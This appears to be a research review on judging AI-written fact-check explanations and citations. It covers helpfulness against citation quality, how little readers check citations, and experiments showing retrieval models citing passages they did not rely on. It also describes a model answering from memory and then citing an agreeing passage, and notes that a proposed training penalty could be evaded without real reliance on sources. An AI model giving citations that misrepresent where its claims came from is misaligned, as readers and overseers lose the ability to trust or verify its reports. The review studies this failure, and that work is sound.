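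Showing arguments for both sides made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but they were no more accurate overall than people who read the paragraphs. One difficulty was that the model also had to argue against true claims, such as the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The model counted proposed missions as visits and wrote that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim of more than 13. Showing an explanation with the paragraphs also reduced misplaced trust, but people were no more accurate than with the paragraphs alone.

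Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Transparency*, that measured both people's accuracy and their opinions of the explanations. They gave 406 people, including crowdworkers and journalists, news articles with an AI system's rating of how truthful each one was. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw a written explanation. Explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful, but did not consistently improve people's performance and could make them overconfident. With written explanations, median accuracy was higher but individual results varied more.

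People had written those explanations, using material from the fact-checking site Snopes, to imitate the output of an ideal system. Overconfidence therefore doesn't come only from fluent mistakes written by models. Because no model wrote the explanations, the experiment also can't show how much a current model's explanations would help.

### What fact-checkers need

Unlike the people in these experiments, professional fact-checkers have to decide which sources to trust and what to do when sources disagree. A paragraph defending a single verdict helps little with either. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier research into these needs to argue that systems should show fact-checkers why the model is uncertain, and in particular where the evidence conflicts.

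Suppose a model is checking the claim that a vitamin prevents colds. One trial found fewer colds among people who took it, and another found no difference. An explanation that defends the verdict "true" may mention only the first trial. Adding "I am 73% confident" warns the reader but doesn't show them what to check. Describing the conflict between the trials and pointing to both findings would be more useful.

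Sun and colleagues' method, CLUE, produces explanations of this kind in three steps:

1. It measures how evenly the model's probabilities are spread over three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The measure is entropy, −Σ p log p. With natural logarithms, it is about 1.10 if each verdict has a probability of one third, and 0.11 if one has 98% and the others 1% each.
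2. It uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link words to one another, to find pairs of phrases that matter to the verdict. A pair may link the claim to a passage or one passage to another. A language model then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. It gives the three most important pairs back to the original model, which writes a verdict and explains how these agreements and conflicts affect its confidence.

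To test whether the explanations reflected the model's real uncertainty, the researchers inserted random words into the input. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention a word that changed the uncertainty a lot. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation between a word's effect on the uncertainty and its mention in the explanation was slightly negative, from −0.03 to −0.13. CLUE raised it to as much as 0.10, which is still weak. Explanations from the best version of CLUE mentioned only 44% of the phrase pairs it had received.

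People rated CLUE's explanations as more helpful and informative than those from the ordinary prompt. These ratings don't establish that fact-checkers would reach better verdicts with CLUE's explanations, but there is some reason to hope they would. CLUE points to specific phrases that a reader can compare, whereas Si and colleagues' model had to invent a case against a claim even when all the evidence agreed.

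### An explanation that readers like and that misleads them

Suppose a model receives the wrong label for the anglerfish claim and must explain why it is "true" that a typical anglerfish is seven feet long. It writes that the photograph shows a specimen from the Australian Museum's 2012 exhibit, and that *The Sydney Morning Herald* reported on its impressive size. The explanation is clear and neutral, and it cites both passages.

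Four raters give the explanation 85 out of 100. The fifth reads the passages, sees that the museum's team made the fish out of metal and paint, and gives it 20. The average is 72, well within the range of averages that Xing and colleagues reported. Calibration could make matters worse. If the fifth rater often disagrees with the others because they check the evidence, the model might give this rater a quarter of the others' weight, and the score would rise to 81.

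On Community Notes, many more people would see the paragraph, and some would open the sources. Someone might write a rival note about the sculpture, which later raters could read before rating the first one. But the requirement for agreement across viewpoints would add little protection, since people on the left and right have no reason to disagree about the length of a fish, and the note could still win approval if few raters checked the sources.

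A test of judgement would reveal the problem immediately, because readers would say that the claim is true. But the test only works for claims whose answers the researchers already know, and it has to include wrong explanations. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, the annotators saw the correct verdict next to every explanation. If asked whether the claim was true, they could have copied the verdict without reading the explanation, and the word "false" alone would have scored as well as a full explanation.

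Even a good test of readers' judgement can miss a misleading explanation if the explanation's verdict is right. Readers of the training example with the invented 2021 article would correctly reject the anglerfish claim but come to believe that someone had caught the fish in the photograph. Researchers would have to ask them what the photograph shows to detect this. They could also ask how long a typical anglerfish is, which readers of the original five-sentence explanation couldn't answer either.

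## Whether helpful explanations are also well cited

A reader could rate the imaginary defence of a seven-foot anglerfish highly, even though its sources don't support it. In real explanations, helpfulness and good citation might also be separate qualities, so that having one doesn't guarantee the other. Or they might conflict, so that the explanations people find most helpful tend to be the worst cited. There is reasonable evidence that they are separate, but the evidence for a conflict comes mainly from a comparison of four search engines.

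### GPT-3.5's lead in helpfulness

The table shows attribution F1, the score from the citation-hiding test, next to the helpfulness ratings that Xing and colleagues collected on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Evidence picked by | Model | Utility | Attribution F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 66.86 ± 19.38 | 0.63 |
| People | GPT-3.5 | 72.47 ± 19.52 | 0.52 |
| People | LLaMA2 | 65.13 ± 18.00 | 0.49 |
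| The model | GPT-4 | 76.34 ± 17.88 | 0.74 |
| The model | GPT-3.5 | 70.47 ± 20.89 | 0.53 |
| The model | LLaMA2 | 66.20 ± 21.84 | 0.49 |

(The final version of the paper prints these utility figures under the heading "Entropy", because two column headings are swapped.)

When people picked the evidence, annotators found GPT-3.5's explanations the most helpful, although GPT-4 cited better. Xing and colleagues conclude that an explanation that appears helpful can still mislead. The gap in utility is 5.6 points. If the spreads are standard deviations over 100 explanations, the standard error of the gap is

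√(19.38² + 19.52²) ÷ √100 ≈ 2.8

The gap is therefore about two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for ruling out chance. But that threshold is meant for a single planned comparison, and a table with three models and two sources of evidence allows several comparisons.

When the models picked their own evidence, GPT-4 led on both measures. It beat GPT-3.5 in utility by 5.9 points, which is also about two standard errors, so the evidence for this lead is about as strong as the evidence for GPT-3.5's lead. Across all six rows, utility correlates with attribution F1 at about 0.67, but six averages are too few to establish a trend.

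Xing and colleagues also looked only at explanations with a perfect attribution F1. When people picked the evidence, GPT-4's explanations averaged 83.43 for utility and GPT-3.5's averaged 61.11. They conclude from this that GPT-3.5's helpful explanations are the badly cited ones, but they don't report how many explanations qualified. When they lowered the threshold from 1 to 0.9, GPT-4's average fell to 74.90 and GPT-3.5's rose to 73.22. Since this small change cut GPT-4's lead from 22 points to less than 2, the original lead probably comes from very few explanations. When the models picked the evidence, the perfectly cited explanations from all three models averaged about 83 or 84 for utility.

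If anything, these filtered figures suggest that helpfulness and good citation go together. In ten of twelve overlapping comparisons (three models, two sources of evidence and two citation thresholds), the explanations that passed had a higher average utility than the model's explanations as a whole. For example, LLaMA2's explanations from its own evidence averaged 66.20 overall, but the perfectly cited ones averaged 82.96. However, annotators gave their ratings straight after the citation task, so those who found the right sentence easily may have thought the explanation clearer and rated it more generously.

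### Four search engines in 2023

The case for a conflict between helpfulness and good citation comes from Liu and colleagues, who put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines in February and March 2023. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. The table gives each engine's average scores.

| Engine | Perceived utility (out of 5) | Citation precision (%) | Citation recall (%) |
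|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5 | 58.7 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0 | 67.6 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7 | 68.7 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6 | 11.1 |
| Average | 4.50 | 74.5 | 51.5 |

Citation precision and helpfulness had a correlation of −0.96 across the engines, and the engine that ranked first on each measure ranked last on the other. Liu and colleagues describe this pattern in terms of individual answers, writing that "the responses that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations".

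The correlation can't support that wording, because it is based on the averages of four engines. Within each engine, the most helpful answers could also have been the best cited.

A strong correlation across four points can also arise by chance. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, a correlation calculated from four pairs is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so one at least as strong as 0.96, in either direction, occurs 4% of the time. That is fairly unusual, but precision was only one of the measures that Liu and colleagues could have compared with utility. The correlation between recall and utility is about −0.53, and it is negative only because of YouChat, which left most of its sentences without support. Among the other three engines, recall and utility rose together.

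Liu and colleagues' results by type of question show no conflict between helpfulness and good citation. The next table gives the results for old Google queries, averaged over the four engines and grouped by the kind of answer Wikipedia contained.

| Answer on Wikipedia | Perceived utility | Citation precision (%) | Citation recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short answer | 4.62 | 77.4 | 63.4 |
| Only a longer passage | 4.55 | 74.8 | 53.6 |
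| None | 4.52 | 73.5 | 53.4 |

Here all three scores fall together. Easy questions probably help an engine both satisfy the reader and find a page to cite. These are only averages, and the differences are small, but they show that the direction of the relationship depends on what is being compared.

### Copying and rewriting

Liu and colleagues think the engines differed in how much they copied. A copied sentence is usually accurate to its source, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which were correctly cited but didn't answer the question. Its supported sentences were also the closest to their sources in wording, scoring 44.1 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, against 22 to 30 for the other engines. But YouChat copied more than perplexity.ai and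 still had less precise citations, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, tested the idea more directly, by varying how far an answer departs from its sources while keeping the sources the same. For each of 480 queries, GPT-4 first wrote an answer made up mostly of word-for-word quotations. It then rewrote that answer in three ways:

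- a paraphrase with the same content,
- a shorter version that could leave things out and draw conclusions but add nothing new, and
- a freer version with additional information.

Annotators compared these with a plain list of extracts and with two systems that could look for sources after writing, one built on GPT-4 and the other Google's Gemini.

Answers became more helpful as they moved away from the wording of their sources. One query asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted version listed four passages about the films and directors, and the reader had to work out the answer. The shorter version began with "No" and gave the two nationalities.

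The effect on citations was more mixed. Citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% in every version built from the quotations, even the freest, which shows that a model can rewrite its sources without citing irrelevant ones. This measure is lenient, though, because Worledge and colleagues counted a citation as precise if it supported any one claim in the sentence. Citation recall dropped clearly once GPT-4 was free to add information, and it was only 43.4% for the GPT-4 system that found its sources afterwards and 15.0% for Gemini.

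Copying makes answers less helpful, as Liu and colleagues suspected, but a helpful answer can still be well cited. The shorter version was about as helpful as Gemini's answers, while Gemini's citation recall was more than 80% lower.

### Whether people notice bad citations

Averages for whole systems don't show whether readers reward good citations in the answer in front of them. Votes between pairs of answers come closer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected over 12,000 votes from people who typed in their own questions and chose between answers from two anonymous models, most of them with web search. They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which in simplified form is

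P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + βx))

Here a and b are the general strengths of the two models, x is the standardised difference between their answers in some feature, and β is how much that feature matters. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If the two models were equally strong, an answer one unit ahead in citations would therefore win about 55% of the time.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so a response with a one-unit lead in either would win about 57% of votes. Contradicting citations had no clear effect on votes.

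This is stronger evidence that people can like a badly cited answer than the results from the four search engines, because it comes from choices between individual answers. Supporting citations also went with more votes, which doesn't fit well with the idea that helpfulness and good citation conflict. But the analysis is correlational, and longer answers also won more votes. Since longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, length may explain part of the link between citations and votes.

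Experts seem to be more discerning about citations. *SciArena* (2025), which collects researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, reports that they clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of those votes and found that researchers preferred answers with a greater variety of sources but fewer citations overall. In a smaller, second set of 169 comparisons, experts also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the sources supported the text.

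Experts may still be swayed by the number of citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) examines votes on literature reviews and describes this effect as almost decisive, even when the reviews discussed individual references only briefly.

Language models may not be a good substitute for human voters. Hou and colleagues showed four models the same pairs of answers, without access to the sources, and found that the models did not strongly penalize mismatched citations. When the researchers swapped the web addresses in an answer's reference list, so that titles led to the wrong pages, the models' preference for that answer fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Wrong years or scrambled titles, which are visible in the list itself, lowered it by 6 to 20 points.

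### Trust in citations that nobody opens

An experiment can separate the effect of citations from the quality of the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a website ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and the site added zero, one or five citations. Each citation appeared only as a number until the participant hovered over it to see a web address. Some participants saw addresses from a search for the answer, while others saw random addresses taken from other people's questions.

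Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust. In their regression, citations add 0.39 points and random citations lose 0.27 of that, so answers with random citations score about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. The spread of the ratings suggests that this difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. The direct comparison they report covers only random citations that participants had checked, and participants trusted those answers no more than answers without citations.

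The study's design supports the claim better than these figures do. Participants who never hovered over a citation number couldn't tell whether the citation was random or relevant, so if citations raised their trust at all, random ones must have raised it as much as relevant ones.

For the same reason, most of the 0.27-point penalty for random citations is probably a chance difference between the groups of people. Participants checked only about 10% of the cited answers, so each checked answer would have had to lose nearly 3 points to produce the penalty. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55.

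Trust was also lower for answers whose citations people had checked. People may have checked because they already doubted the answer, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result, so it doesn't show that checking reduced trust. When participants checked a random citation, their trust in later answers did not fall noticeably.

#### How often readers check

Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. These figures probably overstate real checking, because moving the mouse over a citation number counted as a check, and a web address alone can't show whether the page supports the answer. But the participants were paid to ask whatever they liked and had little at stake, so people who need a correct answer may check more.

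Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use language models for tasks from their own work. Even these users checked selectively. Six put off checking until they needed the information for something like a paper or thesis. Six reported inaccuracies but accepted them without checking further, in one case because the mistake didn't affect the task. Another researcher, who had been given false quotations before, looked up one quotation, found it was genuine and accepted the next two without checking.

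Visani Scozzi and colleagues saw models list sources whose titles seemed relevant but which did not support the claim. One participant said the mismatch was impossible to spot without looking at the paper itself.

More helpful answers can take longer to check. In Worledge and colleagues' study, annotators needed over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for the most freely written answers. A reader can search a page for a quotation but has to read and interpret the page to check a paraphrase.

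### Scoring the two together

Because readers check so little, a high utility rating can't replace checking the citations. Seeing citations may even inflate the rating. Worledge and colleagues avoided this by removing the citation marks before annotators judged how helpful an answer was, whereas Xing and colleagues' annotators judged helpfulness just after studying the citations. Even when citations don't influence the utility rating, researchers still have to decide how to use it alongside the citation score.

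The simplest choice is to report scores for both helpfulness and citation quality. This can settle a comparison when one system is better on every measure. In Liu and colleagues' audit, perplexity.ai beat NeevaAI on utility, precision and recall, although NeevaAI declined to answer 23% of the queries, so their scores cover slightly different sets of queries. Bing Chat had more precise citations but less helpful answers than perplexity.ai, so reporting both scores doesn't settle which of those two is better.

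Separate averages for helpfulness and citation don't show whether the same explanations do well on both. Suppose half of a system's explanations are helpful and half are well cited. The averages would be the same whether these are the same half, so that half of the explanations are both, or different halves, so that none are.

Combining attribution and utility into one score gives a single ranking, but someone has to decide how much each counts. If attribution F1 is converted to a scale of 0 to 100 and weighted equally with utility, GPT-4's explanations from human-picked evidence score 65 and GPT-3.5's score 62. GPT-3.5 moves ahead once utility gets more than about two-thirds of the weight. The right weight depends on what the explanations are for, and a fact-checker may want a different one from a casual reader.

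An average also lets high utility make up for bad citations. An explanation with a utility of 90 and an attribution F1 of 0.40 scores 65, the same as one with a utility of 65 and an F1 of 0.65. The harmonic mean would lower the first score to 55, but it still treats one point on a helpfulness slider as equal to 0.01 of attribution F1, with no reason to do so.

The third option is to count utility only for explanations that pass a test of transparency. This suits fact-checking best, since an explanation that misreports its sources shouldn't earn credit for being persuasive. Xing and colleagues did something similar when they averaged the utility of perfectly cited explanations, but that average ignores how many explanations fail. A system with 10 of 100 explanations passing and an average utility of 85 would score higher than one with 60 passing and an average of 75. If failures count as zero,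 the scores become 8.5 and 45, which are a much better guide to what a reader will get.

The drawback is that, as with any all-or-nothing score, one missing citation is penalized as heavily as invented sources, and a different judge can change the result greatly. When GPT-4 wrote explanations from human-picked evidence, the small model Mistral judged 19% of them fully attributed, GPT-4 judged 31% and GPT-3.5 judged 66%. If the explanations that passed had GPT-4's average utility of 66.86, the final score for the same text would be 13, 21 or 44, depending on the judge. Anyone who scores explanations this way should therefore publish the pass rate and name the judge, and have people check a sample of the explanations that failed.

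## Correct citations to sources the model did not use

Suppose someone asks two systems how long anglerfish are and gives both the sentence from Venezky's fact-check that states the length. Both answer that a typical anglerfish is less than a foot long and cite that sentence. One system took the figure from that sentence, while the other produced it from what it had learnt in training and then added the citation to a passage that agreed. The answers are identical, so they get the same citation recall, citation precision and attribution F1.

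The difference would show only if the passage changed. If someone edited it to give a typical length of two feet, the system that had read the figure would write "two feet", while the system that had remembered it might still write "less than a foot" and cite the passage, which would now contradict that answer.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues set out this distinction in 2024. Under their definition, a citation is faithful if three things are true:

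- The cited document is one of those the model retrieved to write its answer.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document had a causal influence on the claim.

Citation correctness is the requirement that the document support the claim, which the usual scores already measure. Faithfulness requires correctness, but a correct citation may still be unfaithful. The version published a year later, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), applies the definition to the whole claim, even when the citation is attached to only part of it. A citation attached to the word "tallest" is therefore faithful only if the document influenced the whole claim about the emperor penguin.

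Wallat and colleagues focus mainly on post-rationalization, in which a model writes a statement from memory and then cites a passage that seems to fit. The citation may happen to be correct, as in the anglerfish example, or the passage may only share some words with the answer.

Causal influence doesn't show in the finished text, so Wallat and colleagues derived two conditions that every faithful citation should meet:

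1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way, for example from a different document or from memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

A faithful citation must meet both conditions, but meeting them does not guarantee that a citation is faithful. Wallat and colleagues tested only the condition about irrelevant material. They left the one about altered documents to later work because it depends on how the model reached its answer. A model that answers from memory after the document is altered produces the same sentence as before.

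### Planting words in other passages

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They gave it 1,444 questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages to answer from. They then took a short piece of an answer, typically about four tokens, added it to a passage that the model had not cited for that piece, and asked the question again.

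One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added the answer, "Carl Weathers", to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited this passage for the actor's name, along with the two passages it had cited before.

| Passage that received the words | Answers that repeated the original statement | Answers that cited the planted passage for it | Rate |
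|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage, retrieved for another question | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". But 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited, not a share of the citations in ordinary answers. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement, so it could add a planted passage without dropping a good one. In the *Rocky* answer, both original citations remained, and the experiment gives no reason to think they were unfaithful.

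Wallat and colleagues also left out of these rates the 30% to 37% of new answers in which the original statement did not reappear, because there was no matching statement to compare. Counting all of these as answers that ignored the planted passage would lower the rates to 9%, 39% and 35%.

A planted passage might also have supported the answer. To check this, the researchers gave the model only the planted passage it had cited. It produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it received all the documents it had originally cited. They conclude that most planted passages did not contain the claim. When the model did produce the statement with only a planted passage, it may have answered from memory or taken the added words as a hint.

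### What the control changes

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage had to displace the original source to be cited.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of that sentence into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still among its passages.

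A raw count of such cases doesn't show how many citations moved because of the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran a control without the words and subtracted its rate:

effect of planting = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

The table gives this effect in percentage points. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web text.

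| Data set | Retrieved passage that the model had not cited | Passage from another question | Passage cited elsewhere: any citation counts | Passage cited elsewhere: only a citation for the same claim counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | −15.9 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | −21.1 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | −18.0 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | −10.4 | 10.6 |

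The control rate is zero by design for retrieved passages that the model had not cited. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always picked its most probable next token, so it would give the same answer as before. Khan and Bhuyan had to run the control for passages from another question. Only 17 of 7,625 control answers across all the models they tested cited the foreign passage, so the planted words caused nearly all of the effect.

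The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, 58 of 69 new answers (84%) cited the planted passage somewhere. But all 69 original answers had cited it too, because the researchers chose passages on that basis. The effect of planting is therefore about −16 points, and the 84% is not evidence of post-rationalization.

This objection applies only to a score that counts a citation anywhere in the answer. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim whose words they had planted, the control rate was almost zero and the effect was positive on all four data sets. Wallat and colleagues also counted citations for the selected statement only, so the objection does not apply to their 55% figure.

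The gap between 57% for Command R+ and at most 14.8% for Qwen on uncited passages probably has several causes. The models differ, and Wallat and colleagues discarded answers that Khan and Bhuyan kept. The limit of one citation may matter most, because adding a doubtful source to a list is a smaller change than replacing a good source with a doubtful one.

Khan and Bhuyan report roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. Like the 57%, this rate was measured under tampering. The other six citations may also be unfaithful, since a model could answer from memory and ignore four stray words at the end of a passage.

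### Training that rewards only right answers

Khan and Bhuyan mainly asked whether training a model to find correct answers also improves its citations. They tested three search agents, which are models trained to run their own searches before answering. All three started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this method, a program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

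The table shows how often planted words attracted the citation when the researchers added them to an uncited passage.

| Data set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents clearly improved. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse than the original model (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8).

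This is unsurprising because training did not penalize Search-R1, ReSearch or R-Search for citing the wrong passage, so it gave them no incentive to change how they cited. It rewarded all three for correct final answers, and also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages and did not let the agents search. This kept the evidence equal, but the agents had been trained to search. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. Agents might cite sources differently when they choose them themselves.

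Some developers reward citations for being correct. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a model judge decides whether the cited extract supports the statement. The judge in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) checks whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer, and deducts points for irrelevant documents. A model that remembered an answer and then found a passage that supported it could earn full marks from either judge.

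Benchmarks may also give developers little reason to reward citations. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a system that writes long research reports. Its developers switched off the citation reward halfway through one training run. The average score on four benchmarks was 61.2 without the reward and 60.6 with it. These overall scores don't show whether citation faithfulness changed.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test as a training reward. A program would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage and penalise the model if its citation moved. This would take few resources, since it needs no judge, but a model could learn to avoid the penalty without relying on its sources any more than before. For example, Khan and Bhuyan always put the words at the end of the passage, so the model would only need to ignore odd fragments there.

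### Matching words or remembering answers

A moved citation shows that the model's choice of source depends on matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have read about Heath Ledger in the right article both times and just attached the wrong citation number the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that once the doctored passage contains the claim's words, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

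The planting experiments also differ from the two anglerfish systems, which both cite a passage that supports the sentence. A cartoon summary with four stray words at the end does not support a claim about *The Dark Knight*, so the moved citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful, and a careful reader who opened the passage would notice. The experiments show that models choose citations shallowly. This makes correct but unfaithful citations likely, though the experiments contain no direct example of one.

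To find out where an answer came from, researchers have to change the fact itself. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it reported the false number, and on memory if it repeated the original.

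One model followed passages that researchers had altered and answered 29 June 1967 when asked when the first iPhone was made. The same model answered 1037 when asked when the Seljuk Empire began, and cited two passages, although the researchers had changed the year to 1866.

Among answers that gave either the number from the model's memory or the one from the passages, the share from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this share mostly rose with model size and reached 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. Models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to remembered claims about as often as to claims from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B did so for all 35 remembered claims and for 373 of the 390 claims from the passages.

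These rates depend heavily on how the researchers altered the text. Abbas and colleagues at first left the original number in the passages' titles, where a model could still read it, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.7%. It fell to 8.2% once they changed the titles and excluded questions that contained the number. The rate was 4.6% when they moved a date by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the small changes give the fairer estimate. For Qwen2.5-14B, that estimate was 8.5%.

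Even this test can't fully establish where the original answer came from. A model might have taken the date from the original passage and relied on memory only because the altered date looked wrong. That would satisfy the condition about altered documents, but Abbas and colleagues would still count the answer as remembered.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those claims. This shows that the model usually relies on the passages over its memory when they conflict. When the two agree, as they normally do, either would have been enough to produce the answer, and it is unclear what it would mean for only one to have caused it. The definition of faithfulness requires causal influence but doesn't specify how to treat such cases.

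#### Why checking support does not reveal the origin

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify remembered claims with entailment models, which did about as well as chance. They argue that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage supports the claim whether or not the model used it. This argument is sound for ordinary answers, but it can't explain their result, because they had removed the right number from every passage. The sources cited for the remembered claims therefore contained a different number, and the entailment models failed to detect the mismatch. A good checker should have rejected those claims.

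The best of the ten methods compared measures how much the model's probabilities for the disputed number change when it receives the passages. If they hardly change, the model had probably already learned the number. This method had an average AUROC of 0.79, but it detects what a model has learned rather than what it used, and a model has often already learned a fact that also appears in the passages.

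Abbas and colleagues calculated when it would be worth warning readers about suspected claims. If missing a remembered claim is c times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound one, flagging pays only when

share of flags that are right > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If missing a claim and flagging one wrongly are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right. The best model reached 45%. If a missed claim is three times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold falls to 25%, but flagging still brought no benefit for three of the six models.

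### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see how it decides whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The instructions were to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

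After the word "Kampala", the model could continue with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured citing by subtracting its score for the full stop from its score for the bracket.

They then used activation patching. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces sets of numbers called activations. The researchers copied some activations from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference shifted:

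patching score = (patched − distractor) ÷ (relevant − distractor)

Each term is the difference between the bracket's score and the full stop's score. If the difference were 4 with the relevant document, −4 with the distractor and 0 after copying, the patching score would be 0.5, meaning that the copied activations had restored half of the preference for citing.

The important activations included those at the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying only these from one run to the other could restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. An early layer had processed "Uganda" in the document, and the match between the two mentions apparently marked the country as something the document covers. Many later parts of the model contributed to the decision to cite. Disrupting a single part could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, while restoring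 a single part typically brought back only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must all hold before the model cites.

They conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names, and that citing may run alongside the writing of the answer without depending on it. This would explain why planted words attract citations. But the relevant documents named the subject of the question and the distractors did not, so a matching name was always enough to tell them apart. A better test of this reliance on names would include documents such as "Uganda borders Kenya", which name the right country but not its capital.

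The researchers also tried amplifying the parts they had identified. A 20% increase made the model add a missing citation to a relevant document more than 90% of the time, with almost no effect on its answers. Weakening another set of parts by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. The model can therefore give the same answer with or without a citation.

The same amplification helped much less on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The model had to cite all the documents needed and no others. It did so for 0.1% of 6,808 questions before amplification and 2.4% afterwards. These figures may be slightly too low, because the scoring missed references in another format, such as "from Document 1".

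Correct answers on HotpotQA also rose, from 55% to 64%, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that citing is separate from answering. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. They also tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

### Whether readers need faithful citations

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two purposes of attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution points to a source that supports a statement, while contributive attribution points to training data that influenced the model to produce it. A company that generates legal documents may need the first to check a document against local law and the second to find which texts the model borrowed from. The same distinction applies to the passages a model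 reads before answering.

If citations exist so that readers can check statements, correctness is enough. A journalist who already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and looks up a page to cite has done nothing wrong, because readers can check whether the page says so without knowing how the journalist knew it. Faithfulness also doesn't make a statement true. The model that wrongly dated the iPhone to 1967 relied faithfully on its sources, while the one that answered from memory about the founding of the Seljuk Empire gave the right year.

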